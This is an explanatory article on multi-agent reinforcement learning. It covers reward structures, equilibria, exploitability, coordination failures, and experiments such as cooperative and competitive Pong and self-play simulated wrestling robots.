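# Competitive and Cooperative Settings in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: What Opposed Rewards, Shared Rewards and Messages Teach Agents

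## Reward structures, messages and what an equilibrium guarantees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents into one environment. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, poker and team video games, to train simulated robots, and to study how agents bargain or divide work.

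With more than one agent, the designer must decide how the agents' rewards relate. Two agents may share a reward, one may gain exactly what the other loses, or each may have its own task and only sometimes interfere with the other. The designer also decides whether the agents can send each other messages. These decisions affect both what the agents learn and what a good result means. A high score against an opponent and a high score with a partner support quite different conclusions about how an agent will do with a stranger. Most of the reasons are mathematical and can be shown with very small games.

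### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists call a stochastic game. It has *n* agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent *i*. At every step, all agents choose their actions at the same time. The transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and those actions alone, and each agent receives its own reward. In the version that most experiments use, an agent sees only part of the state (its own cards, say), so its policy has to be based on what it has observed and done so far. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on later ones.

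The monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) translates between game theory and reinforcement learning. In its account, the multi-agent model differs from the single-agent model in only two ways: a list of actions replaces the single action, and a list of rewards replaces the single reward. The main types of game differ in how the rewards in that list relate to each other.

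| Type of game | Condition on the rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common-payoff | R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ | Several agents share one score for covering several targets |
| Two-player zero-sum | n = 2 and R₂ = −R₁ | Go, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser |
| Mixed-motive | Interests partly agree and partly conflict | The prisoner's dilemma |
| Team zero-sum | Every member of one team receives R, every member of the other −R | A team video game with a single winning side |

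In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but their interests conflict over who gets the 5. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, so two agents that each maximise their own reward both defect and get 1 each.

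Separate rewards need not be opposed. *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an online overview of test environments, describes a simulated warehouse in which each robot earns 1 for every requested shelf it delivers. One robot's delivery does not directly reduce another's reward, though the robots may block each other in the corridors. The overview calls such tasks "collaborative" and uses "cooperative" only for tasks in which every agent receives the same reward at every step. Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) observe in *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* that agents with independent rewards often come into conflict, but that their incentives are fully opposed only in the two-player zero-sum case.

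A competitive task need not be zero-sum. In one of the overview's competitive tasks, three predators chase a faster prey and share a reward for touching it. The prey loses reward at each touch and also for leaving the arena, but the predators gain nothing when it leaves. The rewards do not always sum to zero, so theorems about zero-sum games do not strictly apply.

### Messages and training information

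A designer can choose separately how the agents' rewards are related, whether the agents can send messages, and what information the learning algorithm may pool during training. These choices can be combined freely, but people often conflate them and assume that cooperative agents communicate while competitive agents are silent and learn separately.

In the formal model, a message is an extra part of an action that other agents can observe but that changes neither the next state nor any reward. Game theorists call this cheap talk, and it commits nobody to anything. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) puts work on learning to communicate and work on learning to cooperate through actions alone in separate categories. Two simple tasks in the online overview, both with a common payoff, show the difference. In Speaker-Listener,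 one agent sees which of three landmarks is the goal but cannot move, and the other can move but does not know the goal. The speaker can send one of three symbols, and both agents score worse the further the listener is from the goal. In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, and they cannot send messages. Messages can also appear in contests. In Pommerman, an environment based on the video game Bomberman, allies have a channel to each other while they fight the opposing side.

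The value of a message depends on the rewards as well as on the information it carries. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. The rescuers share a reward of 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty room. A planner who saw both signals would average 6.0. Without messages, the best strategy depends on the penalty for splitting up. If the penalty is 2, each rescuer does best to follow its own signal, and the pair averages 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, so the pair does best to ignore them and always enter the same door, which averages 0. In both cases, the pair could average 6.0 if each rescuer sent the other a single bit, provided that they interpreted the bits in the same way and shared a rule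 for conflicting signals. When two players have strictly opposed rewards, by contrast, cheap talk cannot improve the payoff that either player can guarantee.

The standard arrangement for training information is centralised training with decentralised execution. The learning algorithm has access to every agent's information while it adjusts the policies, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that most work on cooperative agents trains them together in this way. Opponents can also be trained centrally. Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe competitive reinforcement learning as the setting in which agents have conflicting rewards but can train centrally, with access to each other's policies.

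Alternatively, each agent can learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is exact as long as the other policies stay fixed, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, with the others' choices averaged into the transition probabilities and the rewards. When all the agents learn at the same time, that problem keeps changing, and the usual proofs of convergence no longer apply.

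In self-play, the training method behind most of the well-known results, an agent trains against or alongside current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play works with any of the reward structures. Cross-play is a test in which the researcher puts together agents from separate training runs.

### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns the most reward against a fixed set of other policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own.

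Matching pennies is the smallest useful example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 point if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher receives the opposite. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in each of the four outcomes the loser would have done better by showing the other side. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half and averages 0 points.

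Suppose the matcher shows heads 60% of the time instead. The mismatcher's best response is to show tails every time. The matcher then loses a point in 60% of rounds and wins one in 40%, an average of −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 a round. In general, a player who shows heads with probability *p* loses an average of |2*p* − 1| points a round against a best response. The loss is zero when *p* is one half and rises to one point for a player who always shows the same side.

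Exploitability turns this into a measure of a whole set of policies. Write uᵢ(π) for player *i*'s expected return when the players follow the joint policy π. Player *i*'s incentive to deviate, δᵢ(π), is the return it would get from a best response to the others minus uᵢ(π). *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for this kind of research, defines exploitability as the average incentive:

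exploitability(π) = [δ₁(π) + … + δₙ(π)] / n

With two players and zero-sum rewards, the current returns cancel, which leaves half the sum of the two best-response returns:

exploitability(π) = [max u₁(π₁′, π₂) + max u₂(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

The first maximum is over all of player 1's possible policies π₁′, and the second is over all of player 2's possible policies π₂′. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) and *EMAgnet*, by Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), use the same average. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum without dividing by two, so the same pair of policies can have twice the exploitability in one paper as in another. Under both definitions, exploitability is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

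The score from a match between two agents doesn't show how exploitable either one is. If both players in matching pennies show heads 60% of the time, the coins agree in 52% of rounds and the matcher averages only 0.04 a round, but a best response to either player would win an average of 0.2, so the pair's exploitability is 0.2. Garrido-Merchán gives a longer example, a game that alternates between matching pennies and another two-by-two game. One fixed pair of policies earns player 1 a discounted return of 6.71, although the most that player 1 could secure against a best-responding opponent is 4.74. The extra 1.97 comes from the opponent's mistakes. A self-play score therefore depends on both policies, and judging one alone requires finding a best response to it. A computer can do that exactly in small games, but in large ones researchers have to train an adversary, and its winnings are only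 a lower bound on what a perfect adversary would win.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game satisfies

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of u₁(π₁, π₂)

The left side is the highest return player 1 can guarantee if it reveals its policy first and player 2 then chooses the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest return player 2 can hold player 1 to if player 2 reveals its policy first. The two sides are equal, and the number they share is the value of the game, *v*. This equality depends on randomisation. If the players of matching pennies could only commit to heads or tails, whoever revealed their choice first would lose, and the two sides would be −1 and +1. With random policies, both are 0. Lloyd Shapley extended the result to discounted Markov games in 1953. Bai and Jin note that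 players need not randomise in turn-based games such as Go, because these games have equilibria in deterministic policies.

One consequence is that players can mix and match equilibrium policies without loss. Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria, and let *u* be player 1's return, which player 1 tries to raise and player 2 to lower. Since x is a best response to y, switching to x′ cannot help player 1:

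u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y)

Since y′ is a best response to x′, switching to y cannot help player 2, so it cannot lower *u*:

u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′)

Together these give u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). The same argument with the two equilibria exchanged gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y). Both chains can hold only if all four numbers are equal. The crossed pair (x′, y) is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating from it. Player 1 can't earn more than u(x, y) against y, and x′ already earns that much. Player 2 can't hold player 1 below u(x′, y′) when player 1 plays x′, and y already holds player 1 to that value.

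So two laboratories could each compute an equilibrium independently, and either one's player 1 could face the other's player 2 without either player earning less than in its own equilibrium. Player 1 also does not have to predict which opponent it will face, because x earns at least *v* against any of them. The most damaging reply to x is y, and u(x, y) = *v*.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees only a minimum average payoff, which can be low. A player who shows heads half the time averages 0 against an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time, while a best response would average 0.2. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, acknowledge that equilibrium play may fail to exploit such mistakes. They add that "unbeatable" means at least tying on average when the players alternate between the two seats, because some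 games favour one seat. The guarantee applies only to policies that have reached an equilibrium, and self-play can cycle without ever reaching one.

### A matching game with a shared reward

In a version of matching pennies where both players win 1 point when the coins agree and nothing when they differ, "both always heads" and "both always tails" are equilibria worth 1 point per round to each player, and no joint policy can do better. One training run may settle on heads and another on tails. Each agent then plays optimally with its own partner and gets a perfect score, but if an agent from one run is paired with an agent from the other, both score 0 in every round.

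Garrido-Merchán describes the same game with two symbols in place of coins, and observes that no run has failed and that the average score across runs does not reveal the problem. The proof above used the inequality u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), which holds in the zero-sum game because y′ is a best response to x′. When both players want *u* to be high, the same fact gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x′, y) instead, so the proof's chain of inequalities no longer follows.

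"Always heads" is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if all partners follow it. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, agents from different runs agree half the time. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each self-play run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash in half of their encounters. Coordination is less likely when there are more options. Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers, in which two players win 1 point if they pull the same one. Two strangers with no way to tell the levers apart can expect to win 0.1 points on average.

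Hu and colleagues then lower the payoff of one lever to 0.9. Self-play agents still learn to pull one of the nine levers worth 1.0. In the experiment, they scored 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Two strangers who each chose at random among those nine levers would average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that strangers can single out, so it is the better choice for zero-shot coordination, or working well with a partner never met in training. The team's method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of its partner whose interchangeable options have been shuffled. Agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever both in training and with strangers. This assumes that the strangers' designers used the same method.

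A shared reward can also cause trouble within a single run. The best joint policy in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, because a player who gained by leaving it would raise everybody's reward above the maximum. But there can also be poor equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with three actions for each player in which both receive 10 for matching on the first action, 6 for matching on the second and 4 for matching on the third. Both receive −20 if one chooses the first action and the other the second, and 0 for any mismatch that involves the third. Early in training, when the partner still acts at random, the average rewards for the three actions are −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Two agents that learn independently from such averages settle on the third action and receive 4, although their interests are identical and both could receive 10.

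### Why the number of players matters

With more than two players, the zero-sum condition does not guarantee that an equilibrium policy will earn its equilibrium payoff against unfamiliar players, because adding a player can make any game zero-sum. Ganzfried and colleagues describe adding to a two-player game a third player who does nothing and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. In the matching game, this player gets −2 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ, so the three rewards add up to zero in every round. Nothing changes for the two players with coins. Heads with heads and tails with tails are still equilibria, and a player from one still scores 0 with a player from the other. A policy that earns 1 in its own equilibrium therefore cannot guarantee more than 0 against unfamiliar players. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) uses a similar idea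 to turn a game for any number of players *n* into a zero-sum game for *n* + 1.

Equilibrium policies may still do well among several players. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one in three-player Kuhn poker, a game with four cards and a single round of betting, against ten agents from a class project. The equilibrium agent finished with the highest total, about 281,000 against 254,000 for the runner-up. However, the game has infinitely many equilibria, and the team had picked one that earlier work had identified as especially robust. The result shows how that policy did against those ten opponents, but does not limit how much it could lose to others.

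Team zero-sum games fall in between. The minimax theorem covers them if each team acts as a single player, with shared information and shared randomness, but it may not if teammates have to act separately. Suppose two teammates each show one side of a coin while an opponent names a side, and the team wins only if its coins match and the opponent has named the other side. Teammates who share a random signal hidden from the opponent can use it to show the same random side and win half of all rounds. Without such a signal, the most they can guarantee is one quarter, by flipping separately, because their coins match half the time and the opponent names the wrong side in half of those rounds. If the opponent had to reveal its policy first, however, the team could win at least half the rounds by having both teammates show whichever side the opponent named less often. The two sides of von Neumann's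 equation are therefore one quarter and one half, and the game has no single value. Replacing a teammate with an agent from another training run also brings back the problem of the matching game, because the newcomer may interpret the shared signal the opposite way.

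## Pong with the reward varied from shared to opposed

Most comparisons of competitive and cooperative agents use a different game for each, so a difference in behaviour may come from the game rather than the reward. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) kept the game the same and changed only one number in the reward. They used Pong, an Atari video game in which two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle, and the game ends when one player reaches 21 points. The agents could not send each other messages.

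Conceding a point always gave an agent a reward of −1. The reward for scoring, ρ (rho), varied between training set-ups:

| | Left player scores | Right player scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left player's reward | ρ | −1 |
| Right player's reward | −1 | ρ |

With ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum. With ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever either one misses the ball, so they have a common payoff. The team also trained agents at seven values in between, which make Pong a mixed-motive game.

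### How the agents learned

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a type of program that the company DeepMind had already used to play Atari games from screen images. For every screen *s* and action *a*, the network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. There were four actions: up, down, stay still and fire, which serves the ball. After receiving a reward *r* and seeing the next screen s′, the agent computes a target:

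target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. To keep training stable, the agent learns from random samples of its past experience and computes the targets with an older copy of the network.

The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but it also needs to try others. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps, and training lasted 12.5 million steps in total. The two networks learned independently.

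### Behaviour at nine reward settings

After training, each pair played ten test games with 1% random actions. The ± figures show the spread over those games.

| ρ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before a serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (zero-sum) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
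| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (common payoff) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Behaviour changed unevenly as the reward changed in equal steps. Rallies became shorter as ρ fell from 1 to 0, and at −0.5 they were still slightly shorter than in the zero-sum game. The next step, to −0.75, made them 66 times as long. The team's own figures for rally length therefore show a very abrupt change, although team members wrote in Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?* that the transition seemed to happen without abrupt changes.

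The jump comes from very long rallies in which both paddles sat at the top edge of the screen and sent the ball straight across. A random action could only move a paddle down from the edge, and the agent moved it back at the next step. Pairs that reached this position could keep the ball in play almost indefinitely, while other pairs soon lost it. The average of 409.5 mixes these very long rallies with ordinary ones, which is why the spread is larger than the average.

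An endless rally is an equilibrium at every negative value of ρ, including −0.25, because both players get a negative reward whenever a point ends and zero if it never does. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of the paper, explain that agents may still attack if they aren't skilled enough to keep the ball in play, since one of them will soon concede and scoring brings a smaller penalty than conceding. The difference is 1 + ρ, which is 0.75 at ρ = −0.25, 0.25 at ρ = −0.75 and zero at ρ = −1. The incentive to attack therefore shrinks steadily as ρ falls, but learning a stable rally is all-or-nothing.

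### Serving and the sign of the reward

The zero-sum agents served after 114 frames on average and the common-payoff agents after 393. The longer delay is weak evidence of cooperation, because an agent that can only lose reward has a reason to delay the next point whatever its relationship with the other player. The change in serving was complete by ρ = 0, where rallies were shortest. With 1% random actions and four actions to choose from, an agent that never chooses to serve will do so by accident about once in 400 frames, which is close to what the team measured at most settings from ρ = 0 downwards. According to Robohub, the agents in the common-payoff game first learned never to launch the ball, and developed their long rallies after the team forced them to serve.

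Tampuu and colleagues considered rewarding both players, instead of penalizing them, whenever the ball went out, but expected nothing interesting to happen. Two agents with that reward would do best to serve at once and miss on purpose. Their interests would be as closely aligned as those of the agents that rallied for hundreds of hits, so sharing a reward does not in general lead to long rallies.

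In a single-round game, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the players' incentives. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses this fact in its measure of how far players must share rewards before they all choose to cooperate, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the result. But in Pong the agents influence how many points they play, so adding a constant to the reward for each point can change their best policy.

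Changing ρ also changes the pair's total reward per point, which is ρ − 1 and falls from 0 in the zero-sum game to −2 in the common-payoff game. The experiment therefore varies both how opposed the players are and how much total reward they lose per point. Pooling the rewards of ordinary Pong would not have solved this, because +1 and −1 cancel and leave the agents nothing to learn from. For the journal version, the team rescaled the rewards so that their absolute values had the same sum at every setting, which equalised the strength of the learning signal but not its sign.

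Later versions of Pong handle serving differently. PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, includes a common-payoff version that launches the ball automatically. Each agent earns about 0.11 for every step the ball stays in play and loses 10 when it goes out, according to Farama Foundation's *Cooperative Pong* page. In the library's competitive version, a player who doesn't serve within two seconds loses 1. According to Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, this penalty stops players from stalling, but the game is no longer purely zero-sum as a result.

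### Training runs and unfamiliar opponents

Tampuu and colleagues do not state how many pairs they trained at each value of ρ. The ± figures come from repeated games after training, so they don't include variation between training runs. The jump in rally length is too large to dismiss as noise between games, but it might occur at a different ρ in another set of runs. Smaller irregularities, such as the high number of wall bounces at ρ = 0.25, could be due to chance in a single run.

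In one of the twenty mixed-motive environments in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), the average returns of four algorithms were 59% to 93% lower in an extended set of ten runs than in the original seven. For two of the algorithms, a statistical test gave evidence that the runs fell into separate high-scoring and low-scoring groups.

The journal version of the 2015 paper adds tests of the zero-sum agents against unfamiliar players. Tampuu and colleagues matched an agent that had trained against another learner with one that had trained only against Pong's built-in, scripted opponent. The agent trained against another learner won by an average score of 21–2. Both agents also played four versions of a hand-written program that keeps its paddle level with the ball. The agent trained against another learner lost to the strongest version by 1.3 points on average and beat the other three,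 while the agent trained on the scripted opponent lost to all four. The second agent had learned a trick that exploited a weakness in the built-in program but did not work against other opponents.

These results support training against an opponent that also learns, though they don't show how badly the resulting agents could lose to an adversary trained specifically to beat them. The team reports no games between cooperative agents from different training runs. Using the top edge to steady the paddles may be a convention, since the bottom edge would work equally well, and an agent used to one edge might fail with a partner used to the other. Researchers later paired agents from different runs in the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi.

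### Independent learners in three kinds of game

The Pong experiment used one learning algorithm. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared independent learners with algorithms designed for several agents, most of which use centralised training. They chose four PettingZoo environments:

- Simple Reference, a common-payoff task in which each of two agents knows only the other's target, so they have to communicate
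- Space Invaders, which the team changed so that both players receive the sum of their scores
- competitive Pong
- the mixed task in which three predators chase a prey

Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2022) added three games and reported fuller scores in the journal version. They trained every algorithm five times with default settings. Where the agents had the same observations and actions, even the "independent" learners shared one network trained on all the agents' experience, whereas the earlier Pong experiment used separate networks.

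In Pong, six algorithms played against each other, with a draw counting as a win for both. The deep Q-network, an independent learner, won 88% of its games, and DRON, a related method that also models the opponent, won 90%. MAPPO and MADDPG, which train centrally, won 40% and 28%. However, PPO, another independent learner, won only 36%, so independence alone does not explain the deep Q-network's success. Lee and colleagues note that PPO is very sensitive to its settings, which they had not tuned. These win rates are relative to the other five algorithms and do not measure exploitability.

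MAPPO scored highest in Space Invaders, at 22.5, but the deep Q-network also did well. Players in this game can pass through each other, so they have little need to coordinate. In Simple Reference, the ordinary independent learners did worse than the centrally trained algorithms, but an independent learner with a memory of earlier observations matched them.

The predator-prey scores are harder to interpret:

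| Algorithm | Score of each predator | Score of the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (independent) | 3.24 | −4.93 |
| PPO (independent) | 2.46 | −47.0 |
| MADDPG (central training) | 4.40 | −8.10 |
| MAPPO (central training) | 13.4 | −20.8 |
| MAPPO with memory (central training) | 14.0 | −16.4 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the independent predators failed to learn to cooperate. But each group of predators faced a prey trained by the same algorithm, so a low score could also mean the prey was good at escaping. The deep Q-network's prey did have the best score. PPO's predators gained very little while its prey lost 47, so most of that loss must have come from leaving the arena. Pairing one algorithm's predators with another's prey, as the team did with opponents in Pong, would help separate these explanations.

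The comparison is informative about algorithms, but it cannot isolate the effect of the reward because the games differ in many other ways. The researchers did change only the reward in Space Invaders, where they trained agents with individual scores and then with the team score. They found little difference for the deep Q-network or for either version of MAPPO.

### Later experiments that change only the reward

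Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, vary the reward without changing the group's total. Each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

At *s* = 1 the agents are fully selfish, and at *s* = 1/*n* they all receive the same reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and not at all once a patch is bare. The team began with agents that had learned to strip the patches and lowered *s* in steps. The group's average harvest was 295 apples at *s* = 0.33 and 540 at *s* = 0.29, another large change in behaviour after a small change in reward.

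Clean Up, in which someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, had a threshold between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded run, an agent spent all its time cleaning and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. In a third game, sharing rewards brought no gain, since even selfish agents were generally better off doing what helped the group. The thresholds also depend on what the agents learned earlier. Agents that had not first learned to be selfish cooperated at slightly higher values of *s* as well, though they took longer.

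A fully shared reward was not the best setting in either Commons Harvest or Clean Up. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when they keep a larger stake in their own results. With a shared reward, an agent is also credited and blamed for what the others do, so it has more trouble learning which of its own actions helped. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) reports the same difficulty among six agents that each received the group's average reward. The learners did worse on average than with individual rewards, although their results improved once the researchers removed an agent that acted at random.

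Individual credit can fail too. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking task in which only one chef can supply ingredients. The researchers kept the team's total reward the same and changed only who received credit for intermediate steps. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit. When only the chef who took the step received it, the return fell to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier had no reason to continue.

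An algorithm's failure to train can also appear to depend on the reward when it has another cause. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in each of their environments under three reward schemes. In an environment with six agents, MADDPG and two related algorithms mostly trained successfully when each agent received only its own payoff, but their calculations broke down when agents also received a weighted part of the others' payoffs, and when the reward was fully cooperative. In shorter follow-up runs, the same three algorithms failed under every scheme, so the reward was not the underlying cause.

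## Wrestling robots and hide-and-seek: skills learned from an opponent

In Pong, training against another learner produced a stronger agent than training against the scripted opponent. One explanation is that a learning opponent supplies a curriculum, a series of tasks that become harder as the learner improves. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues made this argument for simulated robots in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017). An agent that always loses or always wins gets the same reward whatever it tries, so it can't learn which of its actions helped. Against an opponent of equal skill, a small improvement changes the result. In self-play the opponent improves too, so the difficulty keeps pace without any work by the designer. The agents' behaviour can also become more complex than their environment. Go has simple rules, but its strategies are intricate because each player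 has to respond to the other's.

### Four games for simulated robots

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a physics simulator with two kinds of body, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with seventeen. Two robots met in each of four games:

- Run to Goal: the robots start face to face, and the first to reach its goal on the opposite side wins
- You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to reach the far side while a blocker tries to stop it
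- Sumo: each robot tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring
- Kick and Defend: one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal

The winner received a reward of 1,000 and the loser −1,000, only at the end of the game. The robots could not send messages, and each learned from its own observations without centralised training.

The curriculum argument has a gap at the start of training. Two robots that cannot yet stand or walk are equally matched, but neither will win except by a very unlikely accident, so the win-or-lose reward teaches them nothing. The team therefore began with a second reward, paid at every step, for basic skills such as standing upright and moving towards the goal. At step *t* the agent received

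rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the movement reward and R is the win-or-lose reward, which is zero until the last step. The weight α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in Kick and Defend. This phase usually took up 10–15% of training, and after it only the result of the game counted.

The robots learned several skills that were not part of either reward. Blockers raised their arms, and runners learned to duck under them. Sumo humanoids stood in a stable stance and butted each other with their heads. In one run, a wrestler at the edge of the ring stepped aside when its opponent charged. Kickers moved quickly left and right before shooting, which misled the goalkeeper.

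To check that these skills came from the contest, the team trained other robots with the movement reward left on throughout. Those sumo wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal. Both lost clearly to robots whose movement reward had faded out during training. But robots trained either way had an opponent, so the comparison supports rewarding only the result and doesn't isolate the opponent's effect.

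### Choosing which opponents to train against

Training against the opponent's latest version often failed, because one robot pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues instead drew opponents at random from earlier versions. If the latest version is number *v*, their rule draws any version between δ*v* and *v* with equal probability. Setting δ to 1 allows only the latest version, and setting it to 0 allows the whole history. They trained a sumo agent under each of four rules and then matched the four against each other:

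| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The remaining bouts were draws. The team suggests that the best rule depends on the body because an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing. This fits the curriculum argument, since very early versions of the humanoid are too easy to beat. But the team trained only one agent per rule for each body, and three of the four ant results are almost the same, so another set of training runs might change the ranking of the rules.

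Old versions of one opponent also resemble each other. After long training, the robots did well against the type of opponent they knew and poorly against opponents from other training runs. The team also trained three policies together, with each facing current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid trained this way beat the best one from separate self-play runs, while for ants the two methods were about equal.

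### A sumo wrestler in the wind

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a skill learned from an opponent is useful without one. They put a trained sumo humanoid alone in the ring, replaced its observations of the opponent with zeros, and hit it with simulated wind every 50 steps. They compared it with a humanoid that had learned to walk in an environment of its own. Each episode lasted at most 500 steps.

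| Force of the wind | Steps before the sumo robot fell | Steps before the walking robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 ± 146 | 179 ± 54 |
| 400 | 247 ± 143 | 116 ± 32 |
| 600 | 123 ± 57 | 95 ± 20 |

Neither robot had been exposed to wind before, but the sumo robot stayed up about twice as long at the lower forces. Its training had been closer to the test, because it had practised holding its ground while being pushed. The other robot had practised walking and was walking when the wind struck. A third robot, trained alone against random pushes, would have shown whether the sumo robot's advantage came from having an opponent or just from being pushed.

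### Rewards that do not sum to zero

Later researchers often describe these games as zero-sum, but the reward rules do not fit the definition:

| Outcome | Rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Draw in Sumo or Run to Goal | −1,000 for both | −2,000 |
| Blocker stops the runner and ends on its feet | 1,000 and −1,000 | 0 |
| Blocker stops the runner but ends on the ground | 0 and −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Goalkeeper saves, touches the ball and stays standing | 2,000 and −1,000 | 1,000 |

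The goalkeeper's reward of 2,000 includes 500 for touching the ball and 500 for staying upright. Bansal and colleagues added these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

Punishing draws makes agents take more risks. Suppose a wrestler can either play safe and always draw, or attack and win 30% of its bouts and lose the other 70%. Under the actual rule, attacking averages −400 and playing safe averages −1,000, so the wrestler should attack. If draws were worth 0, as in a zero-sum version, playing safe would be better.

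The rule also removes the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. That guarantee holds because an opponent that maximises its own reward also minimises the other player's. In this version of Sumo, a wrestler that cannot win gets −1,000 whether it draws or loses, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome, but its opponent gets −1,000 for a draw and 1,000 for a win. A policy can therefore earn a good return against one best-responding opponent and a poor return against another.

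Because of its bonuses, the goalkeeper can earn a higher reward while conceding more goals. A goalkeeper that saves 90% of shots without touching the ball, and always ends on the ground, averages a reward of 800. One that saves only 70%, but touches the ball and stays up each time, averages 1,100. Win rate therefore differs slightly from what these agents learned to maximise.

### New opponents for the frozen robots

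Bansal and colleagues published their trained policies, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used them in *Adversarial Policies* to test how robust self-play had made the robots. They froze the policy of one robot, the victim, and trained an adversary from scratch to beat it. The adversary could observe the victim's behaviour but had no access to its network, and it trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had.

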